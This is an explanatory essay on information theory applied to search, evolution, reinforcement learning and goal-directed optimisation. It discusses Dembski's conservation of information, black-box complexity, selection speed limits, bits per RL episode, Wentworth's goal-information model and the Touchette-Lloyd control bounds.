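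The researchers then tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the largest version gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated strings of ten binary digits with GPT-2 networks that had random parameters and no training. Strings that repeat a short pattern came out exponentially more often than strings that don't. This test counted only repetition as simplicity, so it is narrower evidence than the GPT-3 result.

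Goldblum and colleagues go further than their experiments justify when they conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. Wolpert's point was that anyone who trusts a learning method is assuming something about which functions are likely. The experiments are evidence for one such assumption, but they don't remove the need to make one. Researchers also tend to collect data from which they expect to learn something, so published datasets are probably more regular than the world as a whole. And a short program is not always easy for a network to learn. The paper cites work in which transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3, fail on simple problems with recursive structure.

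However, choosing a suitable learning method can take little information. Picking one model out of 100 million takes 26.6 bits. If a researcher picks the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples, the formula in the paper puts its error on those examples within 2.4 percentage points of its true error rate, with 99 per cent confidence. (The paper gives a looser limit of 3.4.) The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A moderate amount of data can therefore be enough to choose a good method, if the list contains one and new cases resemble the old ones.

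### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks respond to appeals to structure in general by arguing that a search must suit the regularities it exploits, and that this fit needs explaining just as much as the search's original success did.

Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, imagines treasure buried on an island too large to search by random digging, and a map that leads straight to it. Most conceivable maps of the island don't lead to the treasure, so the owner of the right map must have had some way of telling it from the rest. According to Dembski's theorem, finding the right map takes at least as much information as finding the treasure.

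The theorem follows from Markov's inequality, which also underlies Montañez's count of favourable problems. If a process picks a search from a pool, and searches picked this way succeed with probability p on average, then the chance of picking one that succeeds with probability q or more is at most p/q. Finding such a search therefore has a difficulty of at least log2(q/p) bits, which is the active information the search provides. If 2^40 informants each name a different setting for the forty-switch lock, picking the honest one is a 40-bit problem, just like opening the lock.

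The same argument applies at every level. If a better pool made a good search likely, and some process picked that pool from a wider collection that averaged p, then picking the pool required at least as many bits as it saved. The theorem is correct in this form, which assumes only that a process picked the search and that its picks would average no better than p on the target.

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, prove a stronger version in which the difficulty of finding a search grows exponentially with its active information. They represent a search by the list of probabilities with which it ends on each of K candidates, and they treat every possible list as equally likely. With one correct candidate, the share of lists that give it a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). For a search as good as the thirty-switch tip, q is 1/1,024 and the difficulty is about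 1.5 billion bits.

An informant can give the same tip in 30 bits. The figures differ so much because nearly all the lists spread their probability thinly over the whole space, so a list concentrated on 1,024 settings is extremely rare. The exponential figure depends on averaging evenly over all the lists, and nothing about locks or informants gives us reason to think that searches arise from an even draw of this kind.

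Dembski and Marks use these results to argue for intelligent design, the view that features of living things require an intelligent cause. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, published in Evolution News & Views, Dembski writes that conservation of information is gaining currency in the intelligent design community and is mainly his and Marks's work. According to his 2006 paper, either an intelligence created the information in a successful search, or physical processes carried it forward from information that already existed. He then cites Holmes Rolston's view that the evidence does not support the second possibility. In a reply to a critic, Dembski (2022) wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". His *Nature's Missing Law of Information* introduces a monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information".

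### The dispute about evolution

In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English answer a later paper by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks that relies on the p/q bound. They first object that the pool includes processes that ignore fitness, move away from it or search for nothing, because the theorem represents a search only by where it ends up. A process in which fitter organisms leave more descendants is already a rare member of this pool, and Felsenstein and English see no need for a designer to have picked it.

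Their example is an imaginary organism with a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases, each one of four kinds. At every step it compares its sequence with the 3,000 sequences that differ from it by one base, and moves to the fittest. The target is the single fittest of all 4^1000 sequences, a difficulty of 2,000 bits. From a random start, one step multiplies the chance of hitting the target by 3,001. English also simulated a surface on which every sequence has a random fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours. Even there, the climbs typically ended on sequences fitter than 99.98 per cent of all others.

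These two results are weaker than they look. In one step the organism compares 3,001 sequences, and a blind search that kept the best of 3,001 different sequences would have exactly the same chance of finding the target. The best of 5,000 random sequences would on average beat 99.98 per cent of all sequences. Climbing can't beat guessing on a surface of unrelated fitnesses if both make the same number of comparisons, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

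The smoothness of the fitness surface matters most. On a surface of unrelated fitnesses, changing one base would be as harmful as changing all 1,000, and the separate effects of two mutations would not predict their combined effect. Felsenstein and English argue that real organisms are not like this, because long-range interactions are weak in ordinary physics. In the smoothest case they consider, 1.2 × 10^107 starting sequences lead to the target within 49 steps, a gain of about 356 bits. Blind search with the same number of comparisons would gain about 17 bits. If each base contributed separately to fitness, the organism would reach the best sequence from any start within 1,000 steps.

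They add that a species only has to be fit enough to survive along the way, and may never come near the single best sequence. The 2,000 bits therefore overstate what evolution had to achieve.

Felsenstein and English accept that Dembski and Marks would count a smooth surface as active information, so the two sides largely agree on how to count the information but disagree about where it came from. The theorem gives the information needed for some process to pick a search from a pool. To conclude that there was a designer, one must also assume that something picked the laws of physics from a pool of alternatives, and that the average over that pool was no better than chance. The theorem supports neither assumption. Felsenstein and English leave the question of why the laws are as they are to cosmologists. In the meantime, Dembski's second option, in which physical processes carry the information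 forward, remains possible.

The amount of active information depends on the target and baseline that someone chooses, so it isn't a quantity that a universe contains. Dembski's suggestion, which appeals to Rolston, that the early universe seems to have contained less information than the present one therefore doesn't settle the question. *Conserved active information* (Chen and Díaz-Pachón, 2025) proposes an extension that measures the net gain or loss over the whole search space instead of for one target, but it also requires a baseline.

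### Regularity and the choice of target

Smoothness helps a search reach a target but does not indicate which target is intended. On the lock whose display counts the correct switches, the display would be equally smooth whichever of the 2^40 settings was correct. Knowing that it is smooth therefore gives the searcher no information about which setting opens the lock. That knowledge makes the readings useful, but the 40 bits come from the readings. If the manufacturer had connected the display to a different setting, the same searcher would reach that wrong setting just as quickly. Likewise, a fitness surface turned upside down is as smooth as before, but a climber on it heads for the least fit sequences.

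A preference for simplicity favours some targets over others. Under the universal distribution, "all switches up" is far more likely than a typical setting. But the preference depends only on how briefly a setting can be described in a given programming language, so it helps a searcher whose intended setting has a short description and delays one whose intended setting needs all 40 bits.

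## How fast can a search learn its target from feedback?

A searcher who is told after each try how many switches are correct can open the forty-switch lock within 41 tries. A searcher who is told only whether the lock opened may need hundreds of billions, because each answer gives less information about the correct setting.

The ordinary lock either opens or stays shut on each try. The first try opens it with probability 2^−40, in which case the searcher gains all 40 bits. Otherwise, the searcher rules out one of 1.1 trillion settings and gains about 1.3 × 10^−12 bits. On average, the first try gives the searcher about 4 × 10^−11 bits.

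The display that counts correct switches has 41 possible readings, from 0 to 40. A reading carries at most log2 41, or about 5.4 bits, on average, and only when all the readings are equally likely. On the first try, readings near 20 are much more likely than the rest, so the average is about 3.7 bits. A searcher who then flips one switch at a time learns only whether that switch was right, which is at most one bit per try.

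### A lower bound on the number of queries

If each answer has at most k possible values, a series of m answers can turn out in at most k^m ways. Apart from any random choices, the searcher's next try depends only on the answers so far, so m answers can lead to at most k^m different settings. To identify any one of N settings with certainty, k^m must be at least N. The number of answers must therefore be at least

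log2 N / log2 k,

which is the difficulty in bits divided by the most bits one answer can carry. For the counting display, this is 40 / 5.4, or about 7.5. Seven answers can turn out in about 195 billion ways, too few for 1.1 trillion settings, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than eight queries. In fact the minimum is at least nine, because the searcher still has to enter the setting after eight answers have identified it.

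For a lock that only opens or stays shut, k is 2 and the bound is 40 answers, but the best method needs roughly 550 billion tries on average. Reaching the bound would require each answer to be as uncertain as a coin flip, and nearly every answer from this lock is "shut". An informant who answers questions such as "is the first switch up?" also gives at most one bit per answer, but each answer halves the number of remaining settings, so 40 questions are enough.

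*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) studies tests that accept or reject a complete answer. If every k-bit answer is equally likely, a searcher needs 2^k − 1 tests to be certain of finding the right one, since the last remaining candidate needs no test.

### Black-box complexity

*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) turns this kind of counting into a general theory. An algorithm is given a class of functions but not the particular function it must optimise, and it can get more information only by querying the values of candidates. The black-box complexity of the class is the average number of queries the best algorithm needs to reach an optimum of whichever function in the class is hardest for it.

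Their results cover several versions of the lock:

| What the lock shows after each try | Average queries with the best method |
|---|---|
| Only whether it is open | 550 billion |
| The number of correct switches | Between 7 and 41 |
| The number of correct switches before the first wrong one | About 21 |
| A total to which each correct switch adds a different power of two | About 2 |
| The number of switches that are up, until it opens | 550 billion |

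Researchers call the first version a needle in a haystack, since each failure rules out only one setting.

With the third display, the searcher starts from a random setting and sees the position of the first mistake. On the next try, the searcher corrects that switch and sets all the later ones at random. Each switch has a one in two chance of being wrong when the search reaches it, and each mistake adds one try, so the search takes 1 + 20 = 21 tries on average. With the fourth display, the search takes about two tries, because a single total shows exactly which switches are correct and so can carry all 40 bits.

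The last display has as many possible readings as the second, but they give almost no information about the combination until the lock opens. Until then, they only show how many switches are raised, which the searcher could count without touching the lock. Droste and colleagues call this kind of function a trap, because a search that climbs towards higher readings usually ends with every switch up and can take far longer than random guessing.

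A search can be slow even when feedback always offers a way to improve. Droste and colleagues consider the class of functions on which every setting except the best has a neighbour with a higher value, and prove that its black-box complexity grows exponentially with the number of switches. Their proof uses functions whose values rise along a long path that winds at random through neighbouring settings. A searcher on the path can find the next step, but shortcuts are very hard to find.

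Black-box complexity counts queries and ignores computation. Anil and Wiegand (2011), in *Domain Specific Analysis and Modeling of Optimal Elimination of Fitness Functions*, describe a method that starts with a table of the value each possible function gives to each candidate. It eliminates every function that an answer contradicts, and chooses each query to minimise the expected number of further queries. No method needs fewer queries on average, but the table for the counting display would have about 10^24 entries.

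Droste and colleagues give an example in which the searcher has all the information it needs but must still work out the answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest group of people in a network of 100 who all know one another, and with each query the searcher can ask whether the members of a proposed group all know one another. The searcher can ask about all 4,950 pairs, work out the largest group, and submit it as query 4,951. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, the time needed to work out the largest group grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the network.

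### Testing for a target and locating it

Droste and colleagues point out that anyone with a written description of a needle-in-a-haystack function can read off its optimum immediately. Similarly, a locksmith who takes the forty-switch lock apart can see the combination in the mechanism. A burglar who can only try settings has access to the same 40 bits but learns almost none of them from each failed attempt. A reliable test for the target therefore contains the information needed to identify it, but that information may be very slow to extract.

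Computing power can replace guidance only where such a test exists. A burglar who could check a billion settings a second on an exact electronic copy of the lock would find the combination in about nine minutes on average, without any hints. Without the copy or the lock itself, no amount of computing would help. Even with a perfect test, the search may take too long to be practical. At the same speed, a lock with 100 switches would take about 20 trillion years.

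The test must also be reliable enough for the size of the search. If the electronic copy wrongly accepts one setting in a million, it will accept about 1.1 million wrong settings along with the right one. It can then provide only about 20 of the 40 bits needed to identify the right setting. If the copy makes the same mistakes every time, running it again or using a faster computer will not provide the rest.

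### Natural selection

In evolution, each organism is a try, and its survival and reproduction are the feedback. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024), the geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat natural selection as a way of gaining information about the environment.

The share of offspring that die limits how strongly selection can favour a genotype. If half survive, a genotype's share of the survivors can be at most twice its share of the offspring. This doubling is a gain of one bit, so the limit is one bit per generation. If one in eight survives, the limit is 3 bits. Robert Worden proposed a limit of this kind in 1995. As Worden (2022) restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, the genetic information expressed in part of an organism can't grow faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on that part.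 He estimated this rate at around one bit per generation for mammals.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate from this figure how much meaningful information the human genome could hold. A page on the discussion site LessWrong summarises the argument and what went wrong with it. Copying errors constantly add harmful mutations, and Yudkowsky reasoned that removing each one eventually requires a death. He assumed that selection provides about one bit per generation and that copying makes one error per 100 million DNA bases. He concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

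Computer simulations contradicted this limit, which rested on the mistaken assumption that one death removes only one mutation. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by roughly √N mutations. Removing the worse half therefore lowers the average by about √N. The amount of information that selection can maintain is then proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. With the same rough figures, the limit becomes 10^16 bases, which is millions of times the length of the human genome and too high to be a practical constraint. This calculation assumes that selection always removes the least fit, which real selection does not always do, so the true limit could be much lower.

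Sexual reproduction makes a similar difference to how fast a population gains information. The physicist David MacKay showed that selection can acquire information faster when recombination mixes the parents' genes than when offspring inherit all their genes from one parent. Suppose 10,000 sites in a genome each have a better and a worse variant, both equally common, and only the fitter half of each generation breeds. Individuals start with an average of 5,000 better variants, with a standard deviation of 50, so the breeding half averages about 40 more than the whole population. If mating fully reshuffles the variants and none disappears by chance, the better variant takes over at all 10,000 sites in about 200 generations, an average gain of about 50 bits per generation.

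Without mating, an individual with all 10,000 better variants would have to come from a line that started with an expected frequency of 2^−10,000. Even if such an individual existed at the start, its line would take 10,000 generations to spread through the population if its frequency doubled every generation. The one-bit limit applies to genotypes that parents pass on whole. Populations with recombination can exceed it because each death tends to reduce the frequency of worse variants at many sites at once, and the survivors' offspring can combine better variants that no single parent had.

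Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define genetic information as the KL divergence between what evolution produces with selection and what it would produce without it. A DNA base that selection fully determines counts as 2 bits. The information in the make-up of a population can then rise in one generation by at most

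k × N × C bits.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how much differences in fitness shift the odds of becoming a parent. If half the individuals leave no offspring and the rest reproduce equally, C is one bit. For a sexual population of 1,000 with selection on both parents, the limit is then 2,000 bits per generation.

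This figure is far above Worden's partly because it covers the whole mix of genotypes in a population, including patterns of variation that no single genome contains. It is also only an upper limit. In one of the paper's examples, a population of 40 asexual organisms has two variants, one of them 5 per cent fitter. C is then at most about 0.0004 bits, which limits the gain to 0.017 bits per generation, or one bit in nearly 60 generations.

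Hledík and colleagues also find that selection gains the most information for a given cost when it acts weakly at each of many sites. They estimate that the human genome could conceivably hold at most 6 billion bits, but think the actual amount is probably far lower. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that the environment also limits the total, because organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them.

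### Reinforcement learning

Developers train large language models in stages that provide very different amounts of feedback. In pre-training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and the text supplies the right answer every time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, often just pass or fail, after writing thousands of tokens. Each attempt is called an episode.

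In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information each token provides in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a choice among 100,000 possible tokens could supply about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that each provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail episode provides at most one bit. The reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode on hard mathematics problems, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million tokens, which would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token.

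An attempt provides the maximum of one bit only when the pass rate is 50 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who made a similar comparison in *bits per sample*, calculates the figure for other pass rates from the entropy of the result. A task that a model passes one time in 100 provides 0.08 bits per attempt, and a task it passes one time in 100,000 provides about 0.0002 bits. The forty-switch lock is an extreme case of this. Patel therefore recommends keeping tasks at a difficulty where the model succeeds reasonably often, for instance by letting it play against an opponent of similar strength.

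Patel also says that once the pass rate exceeds one half, reinforcement learning provides more information per sample than being shown the answer. But Patel is comparing the surprise of a single correct answer with an average over passes and failures. Someone who sees the right answer also learns whether their own guess was right, so on average the answer provides at least as much information as the pass-or-fail result.

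Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the figure of about one bit per episode from how policy gradients, a common family of methods, update a model. Each update multiplies a direction, which depends on what the model wrote, by a number, which depends on how much better or worse the score was than expected. Only the number depends on what the scorer rewards, so the update can't carry more information about the target than the number does. If the number has B possible values, the limit is log2 B bits per episode, however large the model is.

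In one of the laboratory's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, these provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, which at the same rate provided at most about two-thirds of a megabyte. The laboratory cautions that other methods could learn more per episode, for example by training a model to predict what it will observe. Its argument also fits mathematics problems better than tasks in which a model runs code and reads error messages, because those messages can add information about the target to the direction of the update.

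All these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Yueksel measured the gap between information supplied and information used by giving a small neural network clues about hidden strings of bits. Within a fixed amount of training, the network used all the information when the puzzle had 5 hidden dimensions and none when it had 11.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can succeed with so little information because the skills it teaches are deep but narrow. He adds that partial credit could raise the number of bits per episode, and that a bit about success at a task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an explicitly speculative reply to Ord and Patel, develops the last point. It argues that most of the information in pre-training concerns details that don't affect whether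 a model succeeds at a given task, whereas every bit of reward is about that success, provided that the reward measures what the developers want. The post cites the finding that models improve less than they do with reinforcement learning when they learn to predict the tokens of their own successful attempts, even though that training gives feedback on every token.

The argument works only for a model that is already close to success. A model that solves a problem one time in 100 needs just 6.6 bits of active information to solve it every time, and one change in its behaviour may improve its results on thousands of problems. A model that never succeeds receives the same reward every time, so it learns nothing. The post accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch in this way.

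*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that few bits are needed. It describes an experiment that restricted training to 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 208 bits in total. This raised a model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from adjusting all 7.6 billion of its parameters. The trained model could retain at most 208 bits of the information in the rewards. So few bits could improve the score this much because the model could already do much of the mathematics.

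Low information per token does not by itself explain how reinforcement learning responds to more computing power. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers must increase training 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing power per answer. If every token of reinforcement learning supplied the same small fraction of a bit, training would need more computing power throughout, but each tenfold increase would bring as much improvement as before. The returns would shrink only if the information per token fell as training continued, as it does when episodes grow longer.

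### Comparisons by people

Developers also train models on human judgements. When a person chooses the better of two answers, the choice provides at most one bit, so 100,000 choices provide at most 100,000 bits. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, a model receives that much information from about 33,000 tokens of text.

The actual amount is smaller if the choices are predictable or people make mistakes. A choice that a model could predict with 90 per cent confidence provides 0.47 bits on average. Richer questions can provide more. Ranking four answers from best to worst means choosing among 24 possible orders, which provides up to 4.6 bits, and a written explanation could provide many more.

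The number of bits also depends on which answers people compare and what they can tell about each one. If a judge could tell which of two settings of the forty-switch lock had more correct switches, forty comparisons between settings that differ in one switch would reveal the combination. If the judge could tell only whether each setting opened the lock, almost every comparison would be a tie.

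## How does knowing the goal differ from knowing the world?

The locksmith in the corridor of sixteen doors can know every combination, 640 bits in total, and still lack the 4 bits that identify the door the employer wants open.

Decision theory represents knowledge of the world as a probability P(y|a) for each outcome y of each action a, and knowledge of the goal as a utility U(y) for each outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of P(y|a) × U(y) over all outcomes. Learning about locks changes P but not U.

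### A model with a goal and an observation

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a model with four variables. The goal G is a long string of fair coin flips that specifies what the optimiser should bring about. The observation O is what the optimiser sees of the world, and is independent of G. The optimiser chooses an action A using G and O, and the outcome Y depends on A and O, possibly with some noise. Wentworth defines the bits of optimisation as the mutual information between G and Y under the best rule for choosing A. This is how much someone could learn about the goal by seeing only the outcome.

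This measure differs from Yudkowsky's optimisation power. Suppose a machine always opens door 7, and the employer happens to want door 7. The outcome is the best of sixteen, which counts as 4 bits of optimisation power. But the machine's choice carries no information about the employer's wish, because the machine would have opened door 7 whatever the employer wanted.

Now suppose the optimiser never sees G and instead receives a message M about it, such as a written instruction. The data-processing inequality is the rule that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Everything the optimiser does depends on M and O, so

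I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;M,O) = I(G;M) + I(G;O|M) = I(G;M).

The last step holds because O is independent of both the goal and the message. The outcome of a k-bit message can therefore contain at most k bits of information about the goal, however much the optimiser knows about the world and however fast it computes. If the employer reveals only that the door is on the left side of the corridor, the locksmith's choice of door can reflect only 1 of the 4 bits.

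The result assumes that the world is independent of the goal. If the employer's diary in the corridor names the door, then O carries information about G, and the locksmith can get all 4 bits by reading it. People's wishes leave many traces like this, so for human values the limit is I(G;M,O), which may be much larger than I(G;M). The locksmith would still need a reason to act on the diary rather than on other writing in the building.

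### How much optimisation one observed bit can buy

Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits of the world allows at most n more bits of optimisation. This holds exactly in his smallest example, where the action, the observation and the outcome are one bit each. The outcome is 1 if the action and the observation differ and 0 if they match (exclusive-or, or XOR). The observation is a fair coin flip. An optimiser who can't see it has no influence, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action she takes. If she can see it, she can match it to get a 0 or oppose it to get a 1, so one observed bit raises the optimisation from 0 bits to 1.

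The conjecture is false in general. Suppose the action is a string of 100 bits, and the world outputs that string if its last bit matches a hidden random bit, and zero otherwise. An optimiser who can't see the hidden bit gets her string through half the time, which is worth about 50 bits on average. If she can see it, she can match the last bit and choose the other 99 freely, so observing one bit adds about 49 bits of optimisation.

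Wentworth settled the question with a more extreme case. The action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the password, the guess succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so the outcome carries about a billionth of a bit on average, compared with a million bits when the password is known.

The password contains no information about what the optimiser should send. She could transmit a million bits of the goal only because she already had them. The table shows how the result changes if her instructions contain only 10 bits.

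| Bits of the goal in her instructions | Bits in the outcome without the password | Bits in the outcome with the password |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^−14 | 10 |
| 1 million | about 10^−9 | 1 million |

With the password and 10 bits of instructions, she still controls all million bits of the outcome. She has to choose them all, with only those 10 bits of information about the goal. Knowledge of the world can therefore greatly increase an optimiser's effect without bringing that effect any closer to what someone wanted.

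In the password example, each observed bit doubles the optimisation. A rough argument that one bit can't do much better is that an optimiser who can't see the bit can still guess it correctly half the time. But in the XOR example, one bit raises the total from 0 to 1, which no multiplier can do. The examples differ because an observer can disregard wrong passwords, which produce a recognisable blank. In the XOR example, a wrong guess produces the opposite of the intended outcome, which the observer can't tell from a success. Wentworth left the exact upper limit open.

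One reader of his argument objected that a password is artificial, since people design locks so that a little information gives a lot of control. Another replied with the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. Naming the catalyst takes only a few bits, and knowing it has enormous effects. The objector answered that a chemist must also know what is in each tank, and that the amount of this knowledge needed grows with the amount of ammonia produced. That seems right for the state of particular tanks, but the laws of chemistry are the same in every tank, so an optimiser can learn them once and reuse them.

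### Information and entropy reduction

Touchette and Lloyd had already proved a theorem that resembles Wentworth's conjecture in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one extra bit, beyond what a controller could achieve without observing the system.

Let X be the state of the system beforehand, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. A blind controller acts independently of X, while a sighted one can respond to it. Earplugs are blind in this sense, because they muffle whatever sound arrives. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted, because they measure the incoming sound and produce an opposing wave. The theorem is

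H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction, or how much more predictable the system becomes. B is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a proof that takes the controller's actions one at a time. Consider only the occasions on which a sighted controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes c would do, if the blind one faced the states that prompted c. The entropy reduction on those occasions is therefore at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

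H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty about the final state on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Their standard example is a single bit that the controller can either flip or leave alone, which has the same structure as the XOR example. If both values are equally likely, a blind controller can't reduce the entropy at all. A controller that sees the bit and flips every 1 always ends with 0, so one bit of information allows one bit of entropy reduction. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both the information and the reduction fall to 0.53 bits.

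The limit is looser in a game with five-bit strings. A computer picks one of the 32 strings at random, and a player enters a string without seeing all of the computer's string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees none of the bits does best to enter any string except 00000. If the player enters 11111, for example, the output is never 11111. It is 00000 with probability 2/32 and each of the other thirty strings with probability 1/32, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.938. A player who sees the first bit can enter 11111 or 01111 to match it, so both strings become 00000 when the computer picks them. Each further bit the player sees doubles the number of strings the player can turn into 00000.

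| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.938 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.851 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.637 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.108 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.829 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

B is 1 bit here because the computer might pick only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and a blind player who entered 11111 would then turn both into 00000. The fifth bit alone lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits, so the theorem limits the total reduction, not the amount each further bit adds.

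An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to work out the least a player could have seen. A reduction of 2.17 bits implies that the player saw at least 1.17 bits of information, although this player saw 4. Testing the same player on strings that all end in 1 gives a better estimate. The starting entropy is then 4 bits and the player removes all of it, which implies that it saw at least 3 bits.

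### Why the theorem and the password example are compatible

Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable the outcome is, whatever it is, while Wentworth measures how well it reflects a goal. In the password example, a blind optimiser can make the outcome perfectly predictable by sending a message of all zeros, because the outcome is then 0 whether or not her guess is right. Its entropy is zero, the minimum possible, but it doesn't reflect the goal at all. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

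The theorem's baseline, B, is also generous, because it covers every starting distribution, including those in which the state is certain and a blind controller has nothing to find out. Suppose we change the string game so that the computer picks between only two strings, with equal probability, and a wrong entry makes it output a random string other than 00000. A player who sees which string it picked always gets 00000, which reduces the entropy by 1 bit. A blind player is wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. With one bit of information, the sighted player therefore ends with 3.48 bits less entropy than a blind player in the same position.

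This doesn't violate the theorem, because B is 0 in the new game. No starting distribution lets a blind player reduce the entropy, though a blind player can keep it at zero if the computer always picks the same string. The theorem therefore allows the sighted player to reduce the entropy by at most 0 + 1 bits, and she achieves that maximum.

The generous baseline makes the corresponding theorem about expected utility trivial. A sighted controller's expected improvement is an average over pairs of states and actions, so at least one pair does at least as well as the average. A blind controller that faces only that state and always takes that action therefore does at least as well as the sighted one. This means B bounds the improvement without the information term.

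### Steering towards a goal distribution

In August 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, posted a theorem that uses distance from a goal in place of entropy. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy's loss is the KL divergence between that distribution and the distribution of outcomes the policy produces, averaged over states of the world. Unlike entropy reduction, this measure also works for goals that involve unpredictability, such as a poker player's aim of mixing raises, calls and folds so that opponents can't exploit a pattern.

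For a baseline, the theorem uses a blurred version of the same policy, which takes each action as often as before but ignores what the original saw. The bound is

loss of the blurred policy − loss of the original ≤ I + correction,

where I is the mutual information between the original policy's actions and the state of the world. In the full version, the blurred policy may keep some of the observations, and I counts only the information beyond those. The correction is of the order of the square root of the original policy's loss, so it disappears if that policy reaches the goal exactly.

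In the exact case, the original policy's outcomes match the goal, so the blurred policy's loss is the divergence between the two policies' outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed the divergence between their actions, which averages to I.

The post illustrates the theorem with an agent that has a task to do outside. It rains on half the days. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and the goal is to go out every time, with the umbrella only if it is raining. If the agent knows nothing about the weather, it does best by flipping a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which leaves a loss of 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in either kind of weather has a loss of about 0.01 bits. The new bound implies that this agent has some information about the weather.

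Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't imply even that much. A blind agent can stay at home every day, which makes failure certain and lowers the entropy by 1 bit. The successful agent still fails occasionally, so it lowers the entropy by only 0.92 bits, which is within the limit for a blind agent.

The umbrella example also shows why the bound needs a correction. If the agent's failures all come from going out with the wrong equipment, its actions carry 0.92 bits about the weather. Blurring the policy discards those 0.92 bits but raises its loss by 0.99 bits.

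The theorem appears in a forum post, and its author reports significant help with the proofs from two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The general bound therefore deserves more caution than the exact case. In both cases, I measures information about the world. The goal distribution is given as part of the problem, and the theorem doesn't count the bits needed to specify it.

### What successful behaviour reveals

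Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much a perfect policy reveals about its environment. Their environment has n states and m actions, and all possible rules for how actions change the state are equally likely beforehand. A deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward provides exactly n log m bits about those rules, which is 20 bits for 10 states and 4 actions.

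If the reward depends only on which state the agent reaches, symmetry explains the figure. Relabelling the actions available in a state doesn't change how likely any set of rules is, so each of the 4^10 possible policies is equally likely to be the best one. The figure is the same for a reward and its opposite, so the policy contains the same amount of knowledge about the world whether the agent pursues an outcome or avoids it.

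In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can handle a range of tasks with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Performing better or achieving more complex goals requires a more accurate model. The same model can serve many goals, so having it doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue.

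### The orthogonality thesis

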